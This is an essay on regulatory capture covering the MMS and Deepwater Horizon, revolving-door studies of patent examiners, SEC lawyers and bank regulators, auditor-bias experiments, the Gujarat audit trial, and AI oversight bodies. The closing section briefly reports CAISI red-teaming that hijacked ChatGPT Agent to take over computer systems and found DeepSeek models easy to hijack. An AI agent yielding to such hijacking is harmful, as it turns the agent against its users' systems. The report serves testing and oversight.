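*B* − *K* − *C* ≥ *η*

where *η* is the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating at all. Capture becomes strong once *C* exceeds *B* − *K* − *η*.

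Suppose that *η* is zero and that a food-safety law has benefits of 100 and costs of 40. If the industry's influence then costs the public 50, the law still leaves people 10 better off than they would be without it. This capture is weak, even though it has destroyed five-sixths of the law's net benefit. A licensing rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 95 becomes harmful if capture costs only 10, so even slight influence amounts to strong capture. "Strong" here means that the public would be better off without the rule, not that the industry has a high degree of control over the agency. Carpenter uses the word in roughly the latter sense in ProMarket, where strong capture means that the industry effectively writes and carries out the policy.

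The formula matters because many of Stigler's followers went straight from a finding of capture to a call for deregulation. Repealing the food-safety law would leave the public worse off by 10, while ending the capture would leave it better off by 50. Even when capture is strong, a new agency may be better than none, because an industry that has worked to weaken its regulator would be glad to see it abolished. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and say that credible evidence of it is hard to find. That lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because their own standard makes any capture hard to prove.

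### Other reasons for friendly regulation

Researchers have long found that agencies' decisions match an industry's wishes. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, objects that few of them could rule out explanations other than capture. An official's own ideology may explain the match, as it may have with Alan Greenspan, who believed in lightly regulated markets long before he ran the Federal Reserve.

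Elected politicians may also want a lenient regulator. Critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which oversees American mines, see capture in the way it tightens enforcement after a disaster and relaxes it later. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that its enforcement responded to changes of political leadership and to public attention, beyond any influence from the mining companies. Wallach quotes their phrase for the result, "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". If a president wins on a promise of lighter regulation, a lenient inspector is carrying out the policy that voters elected the president to pursue. However, few people choose a president based on mine inspection, and mine owners may have helped to pay for the campaign.

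A shortage of money can look like favouritism as well. One way to tell them apart is to look at rules that the industry wants enforced, such as those against unlicensed competitors. An agency that is only underfunded will neglect these rules too, while a captured one will find the staff to enforce them.

Sometimes the industry is right, or at least has most other people on its side. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later scholars took this as a classic favour to existing stations because it protected them from new competition. Wallach reports that when David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records, they found engineers worried about interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs who didn't want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters were divided, and some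 were among the strongest supporters of expansion.

Statistics on influence do not settle such questions. Susan Webb Yackee studied rules that the US Department of Transportation made between 2002 and 2005, and inferred capture where an industry participated disproportionately and consistently got its way. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if business had won its arguments fairly.

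### What a close relationship can achieve

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, goes further, arguing that closeness between regulator and industry can serve the public. Companies have information that nobody else has and are more willing to share it with a friendly official. Voluntary compliance costs less than forced compliance and can work better. Reiss draws on a model by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, which starts with a company evading the law and an agency punishing it. If the company instead pursues the law's purpose and the agency overlooks technical violations, the company, the agency and the public are all better off.

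Reiss's main example is aviation. Since 1975 the FAA has waived penalties when airlines and their staff report safety problems, except in cases such as criminal behaviour. Between 1990 and 2009 it signed agreements with 73 carriers, and one researcher counted about 900,000 reports. He also found a connection between the reports and the FAA's safety orders. Fatal accidents have become far rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss does not credit the reports with this, because many other things changed too.

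Closeness improved what the FAA could observe through the reporting scheme, but at Southwest Airlines it stopped the agency from acting on what an inspector had already observed. In 2007, many Southwest planes did not comply with an FAA safety order, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the alarm as early as 2003, but his colleague in charge of overseeing Southwest's maintenance was close to its management. FAA staff let the planes fly and even told the airline when inspectors were coming.

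Reiss defines capture by the industry's intentional influence, whether or not it harms the public, so capture in her sense can be good or bad. She reasons that almost any decision can plausibly seem to serve the public interest when an agency makes it. She asks whether an agency that adopts the industry's view was captured or convinced, and says people often decide only after they see how things turned out. That is a good reason to judge a relationship by how it works from day to day, but a definition that leaves out harm makes "capture" a poor word for something the public should fear.

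### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and caught fire, killing eleven workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers stopped the flow in July. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of about 1,600 people in the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the proceeds. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, grants that the MMS looks at first like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history.

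In 2008 the department's inspector general had described a "culture of ethical failure" in the Royalty in Kind programme, a group of about 50 employees who took the government's share as oil and gas and sold it. According to Reiss, employees accepted meals, drinks and lodging from oil companies, abused alcohol and drugs at industry parties, and let companies change their bids after winning. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, adds that nine of the 19 accused employees took large numbers of gifts, and two of those nine had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

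After the spill, critics turned to the agency's safety work. Downsizing Government's *MMS Captured by Industry* (2010) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officials saw themselves as the industry's "partners" and the industry often wrote the rules. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the MMS relied heavily on companies to report accurately on their own operations. The MMS had also excused BP from preparing an environmental impact statement, as it regularly did for drilling in the Gulf.

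Carrigan answers that most of the misconduct cannot explain the spill because it took place in the unit that collected revenue, not among the safety regulators. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he told a seminar that the revenue unit was in Colorado, while the safety regulators worked mainly near the Gulf, especially in Louisiana. Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 press report of fraternising and drugs at the agency's Louisiana office, so the separation was not complete. But gifts to the Colorado staff who sold oil are poor evidence about how inspectors in the Gulf did their work.

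He puts more weight on politics. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. In 2006 it told the MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, nearly 70% of them in areas previously closed to drilling. Both George W. Bush and Barack Obama pressed for more exploration, and less than three weeks before the explosion Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". Public opinion had shifted the same way. In 1990 Gallup respondents favored the environment over economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

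Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Twenty-two of those held between 1982 and 1995 dealt substantially with offshore regulation. In the next 14 years there was one, and it was mostly about drilling on land. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post that cites an interview with a former head of the agency's Gulf office, similarly argues that the MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf expected it to.

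The government itself blamed the agency's conflicting missions, and a month after the explosion the interior secretary ordered the agency split into three. Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue undermined safety. The department had created the MMS in 1982 because the previous collector, a scientific agency, was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in royalties, and the department deliberately kept the revenue staff apart from the offshore staff. He thinks that, if anything, regulation hindered revenue collection, because the two units struggled to share production data. But he accepts that budgets favoured revenue over regulation and may have influenced the agency's priorities. He also found that American agencies that combine regulation with other tasks perform worse on average, perhaps because they are hard to co-ordinate. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) extends his argument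 to the regulators blamed for the financial crisis and Fukushima.

Carrigan's political evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out capture by the industry. Oil companies also lobby Congress, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers legislators. Voters who tell Gallup that they prefer growth to environmental protection are not asking for less testing of the devices that seal a well in an emergency. Carrigan also infers from Congress's silence that revenue work was not harming safety, since hearings would probably have exposed the problem. But Congress held only one hearing on regulation in 14 years, so it was badly placed to notice such a problem.

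Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the baseline could come from the law on offshore drilling, which called for rapid development subject to environmental safeguards. The MMS fell short on the safeguards, because it allowed deep-water drilling before the industry had equipment that could contain a blowout on this scale. It had also discussed safety-management plans with the industry's trade association since the early 1990s and started work on a rule in 2006, but the government made the plans compulsory only after the spill. The industry's causal role is harder to establish. The evidence for it is strongest in the royalty programme, where employees took gifts and companies were allowed to change their bids. The record on drilling safety is equally consistent with industry pressure and with the wishes of Congress and two presidents.

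The diagnosis of capture influenced the decision to split up the MMS, but Carrigan finds that the split did little to change how its staff worked together. New rules in October 2010 addressed the hazard more directly by requiring stricter tests of blowout equipment and independent checks of well designs. These rules would have been useful whether or not the agency had been captured.

### Kwak's reply

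Kwak does not claim to meet such a standard. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, he writes, "I completely concede the identification problem." Every regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it, and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. He still argues that the evidence is sometimes plain, and offers internal emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of investment markets.

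The emails concern Abacus, a mortgage investment sold by Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives, but his colleagues opposed him. Reid Muoio, who led the team investigating such securities, described defendants in cases like this as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney warned in an email against adopting "the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Kwak admits that the SEC might have lost the broader case, but he thinks the officials also went easy on Goldman out of sympathy for people like themselves.

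The emails are better evidence than most because they record an official's reasoning while the decision was still open. They do not show that Goldman did anything to create the sympathy, so they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent and action. Wallach reports that Kwak accepts that cultural capture in general may not meet this requirement, but still considers the results equivalent. The difficulty of proving intent also supports Kwak's position. A plan to change one rule may leave a memo, but years of friendly contact usually leave no record of intent. A standard that requires proof of intent will therefore miss more cultural capture than bribery, even if cultural capture is more common.

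### Four routes to the same mistake

The regulator in the earlier example puts the chance of a disaster at 0.5% when it is really 3%, so each product she approves leaves the public 20 units worse off on average. She might have come to make these decisions in any of four ways. Companies might have spent years winning her over with friendly briefings and favourable data. She might always have held this view, and the companies might have lobbied the president to appoint her because of it. A president who had promised faster approvals might have appointed her without any prompting from the companies. Or she might be a career official who studied the accident record on her own and misjudged it.

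| How it happened | Dal Bó | Carpenter and Moss | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry changed her mind | Capture | Capture, if the industry acted knowingly | Capture |
| Industry secured her appointment | Capture | Capture, if the industry acted knowingly | Capture |
| A politician appointed her unprompted | Not capture | Not capture | Capture |
| She reached the view alone | Not capture | Not capture | Capture |

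Reiss's definition would probably give the same results as Dal Bó's. If the companies' 0.5% were correct, the public would lose nothing, and none of the four cases would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition or the outcome-only definition. Under Dal Bó's and Reiss's definitions, a case could still count as capture if the industry had persuaded the regulator or arranged her appointment.

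Carpenter and Moss's definition is hard to apply here because it requires the industry to knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. The companies' engineers may sincerely believe their 0.5% estimate, in which case the companies wanted easier approvals but did not know that these would harm anyone. On a strict reading, even the regulator whom the companies had spent years persuading would then not count as captured. Elsewhere Carpenter and Moss ask only whether firms deliberately sought their own benefit, and by that test she would count. The looser reading is better for safety, because engineers who believe their own estimate will probably argue for it more convincingly than people who know it is wrong.

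The right public response to an official who agrees with the companies she oversees depends on how she came to hold her opinions and her job. If the companies misled her, they deserve the blame, and limits on private briefings might have prevented it. If the companies arranged her appointment, such limits would do nothing, and it would help more to make the companies disclose their lobbying over who gets the job. If the president chose her unprompted, voters can elect another president, and a rule that barred anyone with her opinions would let officials overrule an election. If she made an honest error on her own, nobody deserves punishment, but a colleague should have checked her work.

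The harm to the public is the same in all four cases. An independent estimate of the risk, which she had to answer in writing, could expose the error in any of them, and the agency could commission one without first proving what the companies intended. Adding a second check requires much less evidence than accusing a company of capture, which should require strong evidence. Given Reiss's argument, though, companies may volunteer less information to the agency if the check treats them as suspects.

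In April 2011 a strip of fuselage about five feet long tore off a Southwest plane in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA, the airline and the manufacturer had all believed that this part could not fail on a plane of that age, so nobody had looked for cracks there. Investigators saw no sign of wrongdoing. The FAA promptly ordered detailed inspections of planes of that type once they had made 30,000 flights, and every 500 flights after that. It did not need to settle whether it had again grown too close to the airline.

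## Evidence on whether money, careers or beliefs move regulators

Ambition and sincere agreement can lead an official to the same decision, so researchers can tell them apart only where they predict different behaviour. An official who wants a job should treat a company better when it is hiring, even if her opinion of it has not changed. An official who sincerely trusts the company should favour it even when she has nothing to gain, or when someone pays her to be accurate. Most studies that come close to such a test are about careers, because public records cover job histories but seldom opinions.

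### Two opposite effects of a future job

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. An official who expects to leave for industry might go easy on firms that could hire her, which economists call rent seeking, or she might enforce the rules aggressively to show those firms how well she knows the rules, which economists call the human-capital hypothesis. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, officials can invest in technical expertise or in connections, depending on what employers will pay for.

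Suppose a government lawyer can press a case hard or settle it cheaply. Pressing hard would prove her skill and add $30,000 to the value of her future job offers, but it would also annoy a law firm where a job would be worth $200,000 to her. If that lowers her chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, she loses $20,000 on average and should press the case. If it lowers the chance by 20 points, she loses $40,000 on average and should settle.

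A study that finds tougher enforcement by officials who later leave does not rule out that future jobs influence them, because an official can serve her own interest by being tough as well as by being lenient.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best test of leniency towards a particular employer comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how broad the patent should be. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Every letter an examiner sends shows both her name and the law firm's. A supervisor has to approve her decisions but is usually too busy to check them closely.

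In the working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised July 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications, dating from 2001 to 2015, with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 63% of applications overall, but those who later joined a law firm granted its applications 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than other firms', depending on the statistical controls. The lowest estimate accounts for some examiners being more lenient with everybody and some firms submitting better applications. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not have picked out the easy cases.

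An examiner might still favour a firm because she admires its work, and want to join it for the same reason. The paper expresses the problem in an equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is the protection that an examiner gives a firm's inventions, and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms together are what she believes the firm deserves. *η* is the part that may be correlated with her wish to work there, and *ε* is the part that is not. Capture means *θ* is above zero, so wanting the job changes her decision by itself. Simply comparing grant rates cannot separate *θ* from *η*, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for things that would change an examiner's job prospects without changing her opinion of the applications.

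Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but did not. They were about 5 percentage points more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Leniency also rose with private-sector job growth. Examiners favoured their future employers by an average of 7.4 points in years of weak growth and 16 points in strong years. Sincere admiration for a law firm is unlikely to explain this difference, because it has no obvious reason to vary with the job market.

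A third test used the locations of examiners' universities. Like many people, the examiners who left the patent office often took jobs near where they had studied. Before leaving, they had granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed in government did not, so loyalty to a home region probably doesn't explain the pattern.

The leniency seems to have lowered patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents than others did. They were also broader. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualifying language to an application's shortest independent claim (a statement of what the inventor owns), but it added 11 to 14 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner.

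Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern in the data as an explicit deal. For example, a junior examiner may avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

The timing of the leniency is good evidence that careers matter, but it does not fully rule out personal liking, because firms that are recruiting may also spend more time with examiners, and examiners may come to like the people they meet. The setting also suits this kind of influence unusually well, because a single junior official makes each decision and hardly anyone reviews it.

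### Prosecutors who get tougher before they leave

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) often move to private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounting between 1990 and 2007. When the data ended, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and the rest had gone elsewhere.

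They compared the damages collected, whether the Justice Department brought parallel criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC lawyer charged the chief executive personally. They did not count wins because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement could reflect either a tough prosecutor or a weak one. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained more than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

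A clearer pattern appeared among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. These firms have the most use for either expertise or connections. On average, the lawyers who joined them had been tougher prosecutors. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in this work, rather than at the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

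These lawyers may have been better at their jobs, and better lawyers both win more and receive better offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for each lawyer's law school and experience, and by modelling who was likely to leave. They add that the distinction may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tough enforcement from these people either way. It does matter for explaining behaviour, because if talent accounts for the result, the prospect of a job didn't change anyone's conduct.

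The cases the SEC never brought are a bigger gap in the evidence. The safest way for an official to favour a company is to close the investigation before there is a public case, and the SEC does not release data on investigations that end without charges. deHaan and colleagues looked separately at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would find hard to drop, but enforcement was no different in those. They could not study cases outside the courts, other kinds of fraud, or the agency's leaders. They also found weaker enforcement, though only on some outcomes, where lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many SEC alumni.

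Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. The patent results seem to conflict with the SEC results, but the two studies compare different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann observed how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her, while deHaan and colleagues mostly observed how tough a lawyer was in general. A law firm can admire a prosecutor who wins a large sum from another firm's client without losing anything itself, but a patent firm has little reason to reward an examiner for rejecting its own applications.

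The same person can therefore be skilled overall but lenient toward a future employer. Patents from examiners who later left for law firms received about 6 to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, even though those they granted to future employers received fewer. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a similar result from the economist Elisabeth Kempf's study of analysts at credit-rating agencies. The analysts gave somewhat higher ratings to companies they later worked for, but one group of them was also more accurate overall. Banning such moves might remove the favouritism, but agencies might also lose some of their best staff.

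The SEC study also provides some evidence on beliefs. If private-sector work makes lawyers sympathetic to companies, those who came to the SEC from private firms should be more lenient. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference.

A comparison of regulators who leave with those who stay can show no difference even when both groups share a strong bias, which could happen if nearly everyone in an agency knows only one side of the industry's disputes. ProMarket published a count of SEC enforcement staff who had worked for the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the upper or middle managers in January 2020 had done so, and only five of the division's lawyers in 2019 had. None of the enforcement lawyers identified from 2015 had left to do such work. Pay, skills or hiring habits could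 explain this pattern, as could cultural capture.

### Job flows among bank regulators

Nobody has matched individual bank examiners to their decisions on a scale close to that of the patent data. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses CVs from a professional networking site to trace the careers of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators over some 25 years. It compares their job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, in each state and year.

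Lucca and colleagues reasoned that if banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is intense. They found that more left at such times, and that the number of people joining regulatory agencies rose even more. They think these flows better fit a "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, in which people join to learn the rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. In related work with Sumit Agarwal, they found that more state regulators left for private jobs in states where regulators had given banks harsher ratings.

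Totals of this kind can hide an exchange of leniency for jobs. Suppose banks hire four examiners from an agency in a quiet year, all of them lenient. The next year the agency issues many more orders, and the banks hire eight examiners, again all lenient, because they need people who understand the orders. Departures have doubled as enforcement rose, even though every job went to a lenient examiner. Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is "naïve to some extent" and cannot rule out distortions in individual cases. It is evidence against a crude exchange of leniency for jobs across the whole sector, but it is much weaker than the patent study's evidence about patent examiners.

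Lucca and colleagues' explanation is also worrying, because if banks pay for knowledge of the rules, regulators gain from making the rules complicated. The study did not measure complexity, but it may matter because in McCarty's model complex policy ends up closer to what the firm wants. An official could therefore move regulation in the industry's direction without ever doing a bank a favour.

The CVs also show how hard it is to keep good staff. Of the people who started in bank regulation in 1988, about 88% stayed for three years or more. Of those who started two decades later, only 64% did, and the better educated left sooner. An agency that keeps losing its best-trained people will have to rely more on the banks for expertise, even if none of those who leave ever did anyone a favour.

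Recent writers have mostly stopped looking for one verdict on the revolving door. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that the literature's conclusions vary by agency. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) criticize the debate for still treating the revolving door as a single practice that is either good or bad. The patent and SEC results support these writers, and suggest that what a future employer wants from an official matters more than the fact that she leaves.

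### What inspectors think and what they do

Few researchers have asked regulators directly about their sympathies and then compared the answers with their work. Makkai and Braithwaite did this with Australian nursing-home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), and found that capture consisted of three statistically distinct attitudes: identification with the industry, sympathy with the particular problems that homes faced in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness, meaning that inspectors did not favour strict enforcement. An inspector could score high on one and low on another.

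Career history predicted these attitudes only in part. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have softer attitudes to enforcement. Past work in the industry did not predict the other two kinds of capture, but hoping for a future job there did. This fits the career explanation, but the attitudes could also come first, since an inspector who likes nursing-home managers and thinks well of their work has a good reason to want to join them.

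Inspectors' attitudes and career histories explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules. This is a problem for the theory of cultural capture, which requires sympathy to affect decisions. But Kwak's examples come from finance, where it is often unclear which policy is right, and a nursing-home inspector may have less room to act on her sympathies if the standard specifies what to look for. Her agency's procedures or her colleagues might also keep her strict whatever she privately thinks. The finding therefore leaves open whether cultural capture occurs in finance, but it is a reason for caution about inferring how officials behave from their friendships and opinions.

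Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. Such departures can make an agency softer without anyone changing their mind, as in the earlier example of the 100 examiners. This finding also complicates the evidence from banking. Tough officials may leave because employers value them or because they are tired of fighting their superiors, and a record of departures doesn't show which.

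Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's character or background, and they called restrictions on the revolving door a flawed policy. Their results support considering more than an inspector's background, but are less decisive against the restrictions, because the hope of a future job was one of the few things that predicted sympathy for the industry.

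### Auditors who believe their own biased judgements

Experiments can separate sincere bias from self-interest more cleanly, because the experimenter decides whom each person works for and what they earn. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an early example in 1995. Volunteers read the file of a real lawsuit, played the plaintiff or the defendant, and predicted what a judge would award. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted much larger awards, although everyone read the same file and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The gap shrank when volunteers learned their role only after reading the file. The bias evidently arose while they weighed the evidence, before they had to defend a position.

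Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore applied this idea to auditing. In an experiment they described in 2002, 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm judged five ambiguous pieces of a company's accounting. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for a different company that did business with it. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had no real client to lose.

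An auditor might still have said what she thought a loyal auditor should say, rather than what she believed. Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in a 2010 paper by asking for private judgements as well as public ones, with a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgements also leaned towards the client. Participants who were pretending would have stopped once accuracy was better rewarded, so they seem to have believed what they reported.

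These are the most direct tests of whether people can favour a client without meaning to, and they support Kwak's view that no reward is necessary. But they used brief and partly imaginary relationships, as did the experiments on group loyalty that Kwak cites. A real auditor faces more restraints, but also has years of contact with the client and a fee that may depend on that relationship, so the experiments give little idea of how large the bias would be in practice. The cases also had to be ambiguous, because nobody can sincerely misread a number that an instrument prints out.

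### A trial of who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to obtain a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could audit only 15 factories a year, and the regulator could cancel the licence of an auditor who cheated.

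The safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors almost certainly did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator to test whether different incentives would produce honest reports. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees,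 with more going to auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements.

The other factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but when the researchers had some of the readings repeated, only about 56% were. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, the gap between reported and repeated readings fell from 29 percentage points to about 5.

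Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported violations more often in factories under the new rules than in those under the old ones, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories under the new rules also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Few studies of regulation measure how changing the incentives of those who check compliance affects the harm the checks are meant to prevent.

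Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which change had the largest effect, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they argue that several would have had only a weak effect alone.

| Change | Problem it addressed | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors assigned by lot | Factories could shop for a lenient auditor | A low fee would still not pay for real measurements |
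| Flat fee from a central fund | The fee was too low, and the factory controlled it | A factory could pay the auditor secretly, or still choose a lenient one |
| Repeat measurements | False readings went unnoticed | A lenient reputation would still win business |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest work earned no more than careless work | It needs repeat measurements to show who was accurate |

The bonus began a year after the other changes. The researchers compared the two years and think the bonus improved reporting further. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because other things may also have changed between the years. A regulator who copied only the central fund or only the repeat visits could not count on the same result.

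The trial shows that a lawful arrangement can make audits unreliable, since the law required factories to hire their own auditors. It is weaker evidence about sincere belief. An auditor who invents a reading knows that she has not taken it, so most of the misreporting was probably deliberate. The new rules also weakened the tie between auditor and factory, which would have reduced any sincere bias too. But the results do count against the strongest claim from the psychological work, which Duflo and colleagues summarise as the claim that auditors closely involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The same audit firms reported much more honestly when they had better incentives and someone checked their work.

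### Capture without a bribe, and capture without a reward

The patent study and the Gujarat trial give good evidence that an overseer can favour the people she oversees without a bribe or an explicit bargain. In both, however, she stood to gain a better-paid job or the next contract. This supports the broad public-choice view, which counts lawful rewards as payment. The Gujarat trial also supports the view that dependence is enough for capture, at least where the overseer depends on the company for her income. Neither study tests what happens when an agency depends on a company only for information.

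The evidence is thinnest for the claim that a shared outlook alone, without any reward, moves regulators. Auditors in experiments sincerely misjudged in a client's favour, and inspectors in Australia identified with the industry they regulated, but no study has followed the same officials from contact with an industry, through a change in their beliefs, to decisions that harmed the public. Makkai and Braithwaite came closest, and they found only a weak link between attitudes and enforcement. That may be because outlook matters less than Kwak thinks, or because the strongest cases are agencies where everyone shares the same outlook, which a survey comparing colleagues cannot detect.

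An agency could test this more directly by randomly assigning some inspectors to one company for five years and moving the others every year, while barring all of them from later jobs in the industry. A separate team would then repeat a fifth of their inspections, as in Gujarat. If the inspectors who stayed at one company missed more than the others, even with a bonus for accuracy, neither the prospect of an industry job nor a fee could explain the difference, but boredom might.

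## What AI oversight bodies need from the companies they oversee

The bodies that check frontier developers (the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) often can't examine the models for themselves. By contrast, a patent examiner who hopes for a job at a law firm can still read the application, and a factory's auditor who wants the next contract can still measure the smoke. Some AI oversight bodies refuse the companies' money, but only the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model that its developer doesn't want to share.

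### The main bodies in December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. Its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had put money into Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and agreed to measures against conflicts of interest when he took the post. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff also leave for AI companies, as the researcher Tomek Korbak did when he joined OpenAI. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and no British law requires a company to provide one.

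In September 2026 Anthropic gave a senior policy job to Matt Clifford, who had helped the government set up the institute and who chairs a separate innovation agency. Anthropic says he will recuse himself from agency matters involving the company, according to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026). The recusal covers decisions about Anthropic, but it can't affect what his former colleagues conclude about their own career prospects.

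The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce and funded by Congress. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed it under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, its first head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI and then founded a research non-profit. When the department renamed the center in 2025, it told the staff both to test AI systems and to help protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. An agency with both tasks has some reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use.

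CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results of one. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and the center's experts found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI itself, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time in taking over the computer systems the agent was using. A company would be glad to have such skilled work, but it is less clear what would happen if CAISI found something that OpenAI did not want to fix.

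CAISI's strongest public criticism has been of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and far easier to hijack. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them. It also had no working relationship with DeepSeek to protect, although an American agency may have other reasons to publish bad news about a Chinese competitor.

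The wider US government can compel AI companies to act when it wants to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Officials who can stop a product but can't inspect it have to guess when to use that power.

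The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and request access to them, including their source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lucilla Sioli, the office's first head, made her career in the Commission. But the law leaves the office to find people who know what to ask for, and the office pays METR, an American non-profit, to help with methods for assessing whether humans could lose control of AI systems.

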